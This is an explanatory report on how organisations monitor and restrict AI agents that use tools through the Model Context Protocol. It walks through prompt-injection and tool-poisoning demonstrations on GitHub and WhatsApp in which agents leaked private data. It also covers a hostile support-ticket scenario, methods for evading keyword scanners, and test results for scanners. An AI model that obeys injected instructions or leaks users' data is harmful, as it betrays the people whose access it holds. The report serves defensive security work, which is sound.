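# Logging, auditing, output filtering, rate limiting and keyword scanning for AI systems connected to tools

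## How AI systems use tools, and what can go wrong

A large language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file, look up an order or send a message. Developers give it these abilities by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs. A tool runs when the model outputs a request for it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in several such steps.

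Companies that run agents monitor and restrict them with controls that mostly predate language models. Keyword scanning searches text for listed words, strings or patterns and blocks or flags the matches. Output filtering checks, changes or blocks what a tool or model produces before the next component receives it. Rate limiting caps how many calls one identity may make, or how much of a resource it may use, in a given time. Audit logging keeps a protected record of each action, including who or what took it, under what authority and with what result. Security agencies recommend such controls for agents in production. The protection each control gives depends on the path a tool call takes and where along that path an attacker can insert text.

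The usual way to connect a model to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, every AI application needed its own connector for every data source, so ten applications and fifty sources required five hundred connectors (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, *Systematization of Knowledge*, 2025). With a shared standard, each application and each data source implements the protocol once. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, reports that organisations in business, finance, law and software development already use MCP, and that its adoption has outpaced work on its security.

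### The parts of MCP and the path of a call

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the conversation with the model, keeps the full history and controls which connections and actions are allowed. The host contains clients, each of which uses the protocol to communicate with one server. A server is a program that offers tools. One server might read files on the user's machine, and another might query a company database over the internet. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

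Each version of the specification is named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. When that version was released, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The July version removed sessions, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client details. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the schedule the project announced in November.

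A tool call starts with discovery, in which the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns a definition of each tool, consisting of a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host puts these definitions into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. The model chooses a tool largely based on its description, which is free text.

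Suppose that someone at a shop asks about the last order of customer C-1042. The model's output names a suitable tool and fills in the arguments. The host can check that choice, or ask the user to confirm it, before the client sends the server a `tools/call` request. Shortened, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "query_orders",
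    "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1042" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the tool and returns a result, which may contain text, images, audio, links to files or structured data. The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the context, and the model then answers or makes another call. Errors are returned the same way, and *Tools*, the section of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers this process, advises clients to show them to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. One question from a user can therefore lead to a long series of calls that no person started individually. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

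Every call from the model to a server passes through ordinary software, which can inspect, refuse, count or record it. The servers are separate from one another, but the model receives tool definitions from all of them, the results of every call and the user's words in a single context. Most problems arise from this mixing.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately so that the database engine can never treat a value as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no equivalent fix, because they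 don't process data and instructions separately. A model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text asking for approval, the model receives both requests in the same stream of text.

Developers put tags around each stretch of text to mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority than a user's request. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tags' effect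 on that activity.

They then applied the probe to text whose style and tag disagreed. When text written in the style of a user sat inside tool tags, the probe rated it 79 to 88% user in three of the models, and no more than 18% tool. The readings also predicted which attempts to make an agent leak data would work. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That correlation could have other causes, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. For one class of attack, they reworded the injected text to remove the imitated style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Models seem to identify who is speaking mostly by the style of the text, which an attacker can control.

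Most injections still fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September 2026, Anthropic described a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an outside benchmark of these attacks.

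A low success rate per attempt is weak assurance when attackers can easily try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 140 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they should succeed sooner.

### Injection through content: the GitHub demonstration

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the AI system will find it, not access to the system itself.

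In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed what this could do on GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected an AI application to GitHub's official MCP server and owns one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or comment) on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained an injection. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, it read the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed code change on the public repository. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The researchers used their own demonstration repositories, with Claude 4 Opus as the model.

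Nobody had tampered with any of the tools, and Invariant concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem just by patching its server. The application asked for confirmation of each call by default, but many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

Security engineers call a component in the agent's position a confused deputy: it holds privileges, and someone without them gets it to use them on their behalf. The attacker had no access to the private repositories and borrowed the user's through the agent. The NSA puts weight on how broad that access was, since the user had granted the tools rights over public and private repositories alike and not only over the ones the task needed. For David C, models are "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the chance of confusion and limit what the deputy is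 able to do. (Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, tie the term to a narrower case, in which an attacker uses an MCP proxy to get around a client's consent.)

The attack ended with exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison describes the case as an example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of these cannot leak data by this route. Agents with all three are common because much of what users want from them is to read private material, read outside material and write to other people. The leak can also be hard to detect in network traffic. Shen and colleagues note that data loss prevention systems often do not inspect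 the contents of MCP messages.

In August 2025, GitHub added a scanner to its MCP server that looks for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls involving public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scanner blocks one important kind of leak, but it isn't designed to stop leaks of other private information, such as a person's salary or plan to emigrate.

### Poisoned and changing tools: the WhatsApp demonstration

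The harmful text on GitHub reached the model through a tool's result, but such text can also be in the tool's definition. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that put malicious instructions in a tool's description. The model receives the full description, while the user may see only a simplified version. The tool's name and input schema can also contain malicious instructions.

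A poisoned tool can do harm without being run. The model receives the tool definitions from all connected servers in one context, so a description on one server can change how the model uses a tool on another. Invariant tested this in the code editor Cursor with a trusted email server and a malicious server whose only tool added numbers. The text in the adding tool's description caused the agent to send all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

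A server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it at installation, which Invariant called a "rug pull". The protocol has to permit changes because developers improve their tools. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients when its list of tools changes, but the notice does not include the changes, so the client has to fetch the list again to see them. The notice also does not require anyone to ask the user for approval again. The NSA found that servers with existing approval can often change their capabilities or data access without new approval, and that users often do not know.

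Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) describes an attack that combines tool poisoning with a later change to the tool's description. An agent was connected to a genuine server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a server the researchers controlled. The second server at first offered a harmless tool, which the user approved. On its second launch, it presented a new description containing instructions about how to use the WhatsApp tool. When the agent next sent a message, it sent the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

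The agent never called the malicious tool. Sandboxing the hostile server would not have helped, because its code did nothing harmful and the attack was in the text of its description. A confirmation dialog appeared before the message was sent, but the user would have had to recognise that the phone number was wrong and read the whole message to catch the attack, and the dialog did not make either easy.

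Two days later the researchers added a version with no malicious server. They sent the user one WhatsApp message containing an injection, and the agent read it while listing the user's chats and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder to carry out, and Invariant guessed that this was because models treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions. If so, an injection is more likely to work in a tool description, and a company that checks only tool results would miss it there.

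### Using up a system's resources

Resource exhaustion attacks disrupt a system without taking anything out of it. The attacker uses so much computing time, money or service capacity that others can no longer use the system. The NSA lists floods of prompts, malformed inputs and tasks that keep creating further tasks as examples. It also describes attackers who submit legitimate but needlessly complex work, which is hard to distinguish from heavy normal use.

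The same damage can occur without an attacker. Gaire and colleagues include runaway loops among the safety failures of MCP systems. In these loops, an agent repeats its tool calls without meaningful user control. Ordinary error handling could cause this, since each failure goes back into the context and may lead the agent to try again.

### A support agent and a hostile ticket

Even a small system can combine most of these risks. For example, a shop runs a customer-support agent with three tools. `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `query_orders` searches the order database, and `send_email` sends a reply. Any customer might write in, so the shop has given the database tool access to everyone's orders. Normally, a staff member asks the agent to handle a ticket, and the agent reads it, looks up the order and emails the customer.

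Then an attacker posing as a customer sends a ticket. It contains a complaint about a late parcel and a request, hidden from the staff member, for other customers' records. If the model follows the hidden request, the agent calls `query_orders` to retrieve records unrelated to the parcel and `send_email` to deliver them. Willison's three conditions all hold. None of this breaks the protocol, because the tools are genuine, the arguments fit their schemas, and the shop's own credentials authorise the search. Since anyone can send a ticket to a support desk, the attacker can keep trying.

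The security vendor Reco describes a similar case from its own testing. Its testers hid an instruction in a note on a customer record. An agent running on Anthropic's Fable model was supposed to be drafting a follow-up, but it queried the records of an unrelated company, even though its standing instructions clearly told it to treat the contents of records as data and to flag any commands in them. This is a single case from a firm that sells protection, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks work.

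David C relays a simple design rule: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A support agent built this way could search only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, so a hidden request for other customers' orders would return nothing. If a shop has given its agent wider access, it can catch the attack in four places: the ticket text as it enters the context, the arguments of the order query, the records that come back, and the email before it is sent.

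## The recommended controls and where each is enforced

In 2026, security agencies, industry groups and the MCP project all published advice on securing agents that use tools. They recommend largely the same controls: check what enters and leaves each tool, cap the number of calls and keep a log. They differ in how strongly they word their recommendations, which component they expect to enforce the controls and how much a log should contain. None of their documents is legally binding.

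### What the documents ask for

The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP starts from the rule that each component should treat another's output as untrusted input, even if the organisation has already vetted the component that produced it. Where text from a tool or model enters the next step, the NSA recommends length checks, scanning for disallowed keywords, rate limiting and application-specific policies. It also recommends looking for hidden instructions and logging each tool's output before passing it on. The NSA advises organisations to log every tool and model invocation, and to send the records to the monitoring systems their security staff already use. The guidance gives no figures for length or rate limits and suggests no keywords. Its conclusion lists "fragile filtering capabilities" among MCP's security concerns.

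The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers agents in general. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. Its "recommended best practices" include layered guardrails that range from simple rule-based filters to specialised machine learning, controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, and unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents. Its most restrictive advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A shop that lets an agent search every customer's orders is not following that advice, whatever filters it adds.

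The Model Context Protocol specification uses stronger language. In technical standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. Servers MUST validate tool inputs, control access, rate limit tool calls and sanitise outputs. Clients SHOULD check results before passing them to the model, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, set timeouts and log tool use for auditing.

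MUST is a weaker requirement here than it sounds. The NSA points out that MCP's own documentation states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. A server with no rate limit still works with ordinary clients. The specification's list of duties also doesn't define sanitising or give a figure for the rate limit, so a server that allowed a million calls an hour could arguably comply.

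The division of duties is also awkward because all the mandatory ones fall on servers, and companies often use servers that other people wrote and run. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, the second server belonged to the attacker, who had no reason to sanitise its output. The company usually has more control over the host, where the specification only recommends checks. The specification lists logging only as a recommendation for clients, so a system could meet every mandatory requirement without keeping an audit log.

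The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is the most detailed of the freely available papers. The coalition is an industry project whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google, IBM and Amazon. The paper sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and matches each category with controls. It recommends that guardrails check everything a server returns, explicitly including tool definitions. The NSA's list of checks refers to the outputs of tools and models, so a company that read it narrowly could leave tool definitions, where tool poisoning happens, unchecked. The coalition's paper includes missing rate limits in one of its threat categories, but its chapter on controls has no section on capping calls and lists only a limit on message size.

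"Rate limiting" also means different things in different documents. The MCP specification applies it to tool calls. The NSA lists it among the checks on output, and the six agencies recommend it as a way to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows. An organisation could follow one of these recommendations and miss the others.

The *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) adapts an existing security checklist to MCP. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, wrote it with two security vendors, Astrix Security and Cequence Security. According to CIS's summary of the guide, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, a request from a model is never an authorisation decision, so the server or gateway has to check identities, tokens and permissions itself. The guide also recommends that companies keep a baseline of what each server offers, detect departures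 from it and deny new capabilities by default. These controls would have blocked the changed tool description in the WhatsApp demonstration until somebody reviewed it.

CIS and the NSA disagree about what to log. The NSA wants the exact parameters of each call, while CIS recommends "logging identifiers, not sensitive content". For the shop's `send_email` tool, exact parameters would include the full text of every message. Investigators could then see what had leaked, but the log would become a second store of customers' private data. *Lack of Audit and Telemetry*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends recording the parameters but masking or removing sensitive fields before storage.

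Some of this advice is already out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July version dropped sessions and removed the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, which let a server recognise requests from the same session. CIS warns companies not to treat that header as proof of identity, but this now matters only for systems on older versions. The NSA wants logs that trace actions across sessions, so developers need another way to link calls. The July version also began phasing out MCP's own logging feature. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, directs developers to ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from software. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* says the new version shifts security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

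### What the host and the server can see

A company that follows this advice still has to decide where to apply each check: at the host and its clients, at a gateway, at the server, or at the point where traffic leaves the company's network.

The host has access to more information than the client or the server because everything in the model's context passes through it. A check there can compare a tool call with the request that led to it. If a staff member asked about one late parcel and the agent is about to fetch forty customers' records, the host has enough information to stop the call. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging at the host, the client and the server, including the prompt that led to each call, and the host is the component that has that prompt.

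The host's records can show only the arguments it sends to a server and the result it gets back. If the server also copies the arguments somewhere else, the host will have no record of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside a system's monitoring boundary, and that a malicious or compromised agent could use them to move data out unnoticed.

The host may also be a program on an employee's computer, with settings the employee can change. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that hosts generally let users turn off confirmation prompts. It suggests that organisations that find this unacceptable either lock the setting against changes by ordinary users or have the server request confirmation through elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question.

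Servers have less information about the task but more about the data. The shop's order server has access to each record's owner and the credentials sent with each call, so it can refuse a search that the caller has no right to make. However, MCP is designed to withhold the conversation from servers. The order server therefore can't distinguish a search for another customer's orders that a staff member wanted from one caused by a hidden instruction in a ticket. If the agent's credentials cover all orders, the server allows both searches.

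The shop can get around this by making the tool narrower. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tools with a single purpose, such as one that runs a prepared database query rather than any query the model writes. For example, the shop could limit `query_orders` to the customer who opened the ticket, in line with David C's rule. The coalition cites a demonstration on the database service Supabase in which text injected into a support ticket could make an AI tool expose private tables. The tool had direct database access and more privileges than it needed.

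The timing of permission checks matters too. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on permissions the system checked only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check for every request.

All of this assumes that the shop runs the server. If someone else runs it, the shop has to trust them or put its checks elsewhere.

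### Gateways and their blind spots

A gateway is a proxy between clients and servers that can inspect, block, count and record MCP traffic. Its main advantage is that a company with many AI applications can set its rules once. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends gateways so that developers don't have to build logging into every component. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such a proxy, covers intercepting tool calls, scanning responses, limiting rates, keeping an audit trail and detecting changes in tool schemas.

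The July version of MCP made part of this work easier. As Model Context Protocol explained at the release, each HTTP request now carries the method and the tool's name in its headers. A gateway can therefore count calls to `send_email` without reading the message body. A server's developer can also mark arguments to be copied into headers. The specification's example is the region in which a database query should run. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that gateways can then use those values to route and rate-limit calls.

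Headers don't help much with finding leaked data. The server's developer chooses which arguments to copy into them, and the specification advises against copying passwords or personal data because every intermediary can read headers. The gateway has to read the request body to check an email for other customers' records.

A gateway also has no access to the conversation unless the host passes it along. It can log the ticket returned by `read_ticket` and the order search sent a moment later, but not what the staff member typed. Without the old session header, it also needs another identifier to link the two calls to the same task. Like the host, it cannot monitor what a server does internally.

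The NSA advises caution with MCP-aware security proxies, especially where sensitive data is involved. It says they may offer partial protection but "remain limited and are still maturing". The NSA's stated reason is their early stage of development, but their design also creates a risk. A gateway that inspects content must handle every message in readable form, including private ones, so an attacker who took over the gateway would get all of them. The NSA published its warning two months before the July version gave gateways more information in headers. That change helps with counting and routing, but it doesn't make it easier to judge whether a piece of text is dangerous.

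### Local servers that bypass the gateway

Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine. The host starts the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, which MCP calls stdio. These messages never cross a network, so a network gateway never receives them. Clients that use stdio may also ignore the instruction to copy arguments into headers.

Local servers usually run under the user's identity and inherit access to the user's files, as Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design*, a study of servers on the public internet. This makes the missing gateway more serious, since the server may be able to read anything the employee can.

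The Coalition for Secure AI says local servers are simpler but give up network separation and central controls. It considers them suitable for development and personal use, but says they may not be enough for production systems that handle sensitive data. For servers that do run locally, it strongly recommends stdio over HTTP because stdio prevents DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious website reaches services on the visitor's own computer. However, stdio traffic does not pass through the gateway, so the gateway cannot monitor or filter it.

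The NSA recommends that organisations regularly scan their networks for unauthorised or poorly secured MCP servers. A scan can find only servers that listen for network connections, so it misses stdio servers. Companies have to find and control those on the machines that run them, for example by keeping a central inventory, allowing hosts to start only approved servers and running each server in a sandbox.

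### Where data leaves the network

The last place to stop a leak is the outgoing network connection. The NSA recommends a filtering outgoing proxy or a data loss prevention system that allows connections only to specific addresses and by specific methods. This control doesn't depend on MCP or on the model's judgement. If a malicious local server tries to send files to an unlisted address, the connection fails. The control even covers stdio servers if their own internet traffic has to pass through the proxy.

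But attackers can often use a destination on the list. A proxy that permitted GitHub and WhatsApp would have let through the leaks in both of Invariant Labs' demonstrations unless it also examined the content being sent. The shop has the same problem with email, since a reply to a customer and a message full of stolen records go to the same mail provider. To tell them apart, a check has to examine the recipient and the text, which is easier in the host, the gateway or the email server.

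The shop's proxy also can't monitor what a remote MCP server sends onward. When another company operates the server, the shop's connection to it passes through the proxy, but onward traffic starts from that company's network, where the shop has no proxy.

In CIS's words, "No single layer can enforce security end to end."

### Which risks each control reduces

The table compares the recommended controls by their effect on four risks. "Prevents" means the control stops the stated form of attack whatever text the attacker writes, as long as the control works. "Limits" means it makes success less likely or the damage smaller. "Records" means it leaves evidence but stops nothing. An injection classifier is a trained model that scores text for hidden or malicious instructions.

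| Control | Where to enforce it | Injection through content | Poisoned or changed tools | Exfiltration | Resource exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword scanning | Host, gateway, server | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect |
| Length and structure checks | Host, gateway, server | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Injection classifier | Host, gateway | Limits | Limits | Limits | No effect |
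| Rate limiting | Gateway, server | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits |
| Audit logging | Host, gateway, server | Records | Records | Records | Records |
| Approval by a person | Host | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Fixed list of approved tool definitions | Host, gateway | No effect | Prevents unapproved changes | No effect | No effect |
| Permission checks for each caller | Gateway, server | No effect | No effect | Prevents access beyond the caller's rights | No effect |
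| List of allowed destinations | Outbound network | No effect | No effect | Prevents sending to unlisted addresses | No effect |

Keyword scanning, output filtering and rate limiting are rated "limits" at best. The controls that prevent something restrict what the agent can reach, which tools it can load or where data can go, and they prevent only what those restrictions cover. For example, permission checks don't protect data the caller is entitled to read, and a list of approved tool definitions doesn't help if the reviewer approved a poisoned one.

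Requiring a person's approval limits every risk but can't fully prevent any of them, because people make mistakes and get tired. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the message went out even though the user saw a dialog first. Logging could help stop an attack if it triggered an alert while the attack was still going on, but a single email can leak a customer list before anyone reads the alert.

### How many systems have these controls

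The best evidence on deployed servers concerns authentication, which several of the other controls depend on. A server that cannot tell callers apart cannot set a separate rate limit for each one or log who was responsible for a request, so it has to use less reliable identifiers such as network addresses.

In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the public internet and actively tested 414 of them. About 380 of those tested (91.8%) did not use OAuth, MCP's optional standard for checking a remote caller's permissions. Across the 640 confirmed servers, he also counted 687 tools that would run operating-system commands with no access control. He cites an earlier scan of 7,973 servers that also found most did not use OAuth.

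These figures probably overstate the problem for large companies. A server without OAuth might check callers in some other way or offer only public information. Servers on private networks don't appear in such scans, and Padilla's 640 are about 3% of the more than 21,000 that one internet-scanning service could detect. Also, 41.6% of the 464 servers he confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, though many of them may have been temporary experiments.

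Outside scans can't measure most of the other controls. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) collected candidate servers from search engines for internet-connected systems, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and recorded the response. This shows whether a server asks for credentials, but not whether it keeps an audit log or whether anyone reads it.

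In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined the source code of 1,723 host applications on GitHub, using a language model to classify most of them. They found that 90.8% logged at least part of the tool-use process, and 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off. Only 37.2% required a person's approval before running a tool. In the rest, the model could call any enabled tool without approval.

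The logging figure offers limited reassurance because it counts even partial logging. Majeed and colleagues give the example of NextChat, which writes a line to its log and then runs the tool with no approval step. A line in an application's own log may help a developer find a bug, but it may not identify the user or be protected from later changes. The sample also leaves out the private systems that many companies run, because it includes only public code with at least ten stars on GitHub.

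There seem to be no comparable figures for rate limiting, output filtering or audit logs on servers. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations omit logging or record only minimal operational data, but it does not say how many.

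## Keyword scanning: how it works and why rewording defeats it

Nobody seems to have counted how many MCP systems scan text for keywords. The nearest figure comes from *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven MCP clients. Five did no static validation of tool descriptions, meaning they did not check the text before it reached the model.

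There is better evidence on how well scanning works when it is used. Scanners are good at finding strings whose form is known in advance, such as access tokens, but they often miss instructions that a writer has worded to avoid detection.

### The four steps of a scan

A scanner first extracts the text it will check. At a gateway, it parses each MCP message and collects tool names, descriptions and schemas, call arguments, and the content of results. Rules can't match text that wasn't extracted. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a web survey that confirmed about 15,300 injections, roughly 70% of them in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. A scanner that extracted only the visible text would miss those, even if the model received the whole page.

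The second step, normalisation, converts different ways of writing the same characters into one standard form. For example, the scanner might change all letters to lower case, collapse repeated spaces and replace look-alike characters with ordinary ones. Without this step, a rule would miss trivial variants of the word it was meant to find. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) places normalisation before every detector in a layered defence.

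The scanner then compares the text with its rules. The simplest rule is a word or phrase. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a whole set of strings, so `C-[0-9]{4}` matches the shop's customer number C-1042 and every other number of that form. YARA, a rule format that malware analysts use, combines words, regular expressions and byte sequences with logical conditions, so a rule can require two phrases to occur together. Some scanners act on a single match, while others act only after a set number of matches.

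Finally, the scanner blocks the message, redacts part of it or flags it. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage defence in which a high-risk match in the first stage stops the message before it reaches the slower checks. Redaction replaces the matched text and lets the rest through. This suits access tokens better than instructions, because an instruction may still make sense to the model with one phrase removed.

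Flagging lets the message through and raises an alert. It is often the sensible choice when a match means little by itself. Padilla's survey of public MCP servers compared tool descriptions with 47 known injection templates and capped confidence at 39 out of 100 for findings based only on a text match.

### What scanning does well

Many services issue access tokens with a fixed prefix and length. A regular expression can match nearly all of these tokens and almost nothing else, so they are the best target for a scanner. GitHub checks tool calls for leaked secrets of this kind.

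A company can also scan for a canary token, a made-up marker planted where no legitimate task should pick it up, such as in a fictitious customer's record. If the marker is long and random, finding it in an outgoing email almost certainly means that something has copied the record. But a scan for the exact marker will miss it if the agent changes or encodes it before sending the email.

Lists of known malicious packages and addresses work in a similar way. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every email it sent to an attacker. Once researchers had identified the package, any host could refuse to start it by name. This didn't help people who had installed it earlier, and an attacker can publish another package under a new name. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) recommends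 that hosts keep a list of known malicious servers, but the paper's test generator could assemble 1,046,529 different servers from ten tools and ten resources, which shows how quickly such a list could become outdated.

Scanning also stops crude attacks that reuse published wording. Xing and colleagues tested six of their pattern detectors, each on the kind of attack its rules were written for, and the detectors caught 98.6% of the attacks on average.

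Keyword scanning is fast. Corll's set of 75 patterns took less than a millisecond per prompt. The pattern stage in MCP-Guard took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 55 for the trained detector that followed it. The decisions are also easy to explain, since an engineer can look up the rule that blocked a message and correct it if it was wrong. Corll adds that the first detector in a system should be impossible to manipulate with a prompt. A list of patterns meets that requirement, whereas a language model used as a filter might follow instructions in the text it is supposed to check.

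### Why a list cannot keep up

A finite keyword list can't cover the unlimited ways to express an instruction. The scanner compares characters, while the model responds to what a sentence means, so a reworded instruction can pass the scanner and still influence the model. Normalisation helps with different spellings by reducing them to one standard spelling, but no similar procedure reduces every way of making a request to one standard sentence. A rule added after an attack covers that attack's wording and perhaps some close variants.

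Researchers have described several classes of evasion:

- An attacker can paraphrase an instruction so that it keeps its meaning but contains none of the listed words.
- The instruction can be in another language. Many models will understand it, but the list covers only the languages its authors considered.
- Altered characters can make a word unrecognisable to a program while the model still understands it. Normalisation reverses only the alterations that its developers expected.
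- Encoded text hides words from a scanner that does not decode it, and some models can decode it without help.
- An attacker can split content across several tool calls or results so that each part looks harmless. The parts come together in the model's context, after a scanner that checks one message at a time has let them through.
- Images can contain written instructions, and a text scanner needs separate software to extract the words.

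Developers can respond to rewording by making the keyword list longer and the patterns looser, but this creates false alarms. The first keyword list in MCP-Guard missed few attacks but flagged too many harmless samples. A match in the pattern stage meant immediate rejection, so Xing and colleagues narrowed the keywords and raised the threshold for a match. False alarms became rare, but the stage as a whole then missed most attacks.

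### What tests have measured

Tests of pattern-based scanners have used different kinds of input. Corll used prompts in four languages, Rai used retrieved documents, and Xing and colleagues used tool descriptions. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, modified 31 real MCP servers to behave maliciously and ran Cisco's MCP Scanner on the tool lists the servers returned. *When MCP Servers Attack* tested Invariant Labs' mcp-scan on 120 purpose-built malicious servers.

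*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a test on 50 generated business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections.

| Test | Scanner | Material | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
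| Corll | 75 hand-written patterns | Prompts | 14.1% | Rate not given; 0.8% of alerts were wrong |
| Xing and colleagues | Pattern stage of MCP-Guard | Tool descriptions | 38.9% | About 0.6% |
| Rai | Regular expressions | Retrieved documents | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| King and colleagues | Cisco MCP Scanner, ten YARA rule sets | Tool lists | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| *When MCP Servers Attack* | mcp-scan | MCP servers | 4 of 120 | Not measured |
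| Truong-Le and colleagues | Public YARA collections | Agent skills | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner | Agent skills | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Microsoft OSS-Detect-Backdoor | Agent skills | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 |
| *Beyond Pattern Matching* | Mostly regular expressions | Business documents | 22 of 30 | 2 of 20 |

The narrow rule sets rarely raise false alarms but miss most attacks. Xing and colleagues' published percentages imply that their pattern stage caught 168 of 432 attacks and flagged 4 of 621 harmless descriptions. Corll's precision figure, with 0.8% of alerts wrong, may come from a larger set than the 524 prompts he reports using. Of those, 248 were attacks, so a 14.1% detection rate means 35 were caught, and a single false alarm would have made nearly 3% of the alerts wrong.

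Truong-Le and colleagues tested the broad rules in the YARA collections by counting a skill as malicious if it produced at least 11 alerts, a threshold they chose using a separate set of skills. This caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Harmless skills produced an average of 106 alerts, compared with 60 for malicious skills. The rules came from general malware detection, and ordinary developer tools, like malware, download software and handle credentials. In their own system, Truong-Le and colleagues therefore treat a match as one piece of evidence and weigh it with what the skill does when it runs.

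Cisco's MCP Scanner flagged malicious and non-malicious sessions at almost the same rate, which is no better than chance. King and colleagues give two reasons. The scanner's rules matched exact phrases, apparently taken from published attacks, so they missed reworded instructions with the same meaning. Also, 52 of the 82 malicious modifications changed only the server's behaviour and not the tool definitions that the scanner reads, so better keywords could not have caught them.

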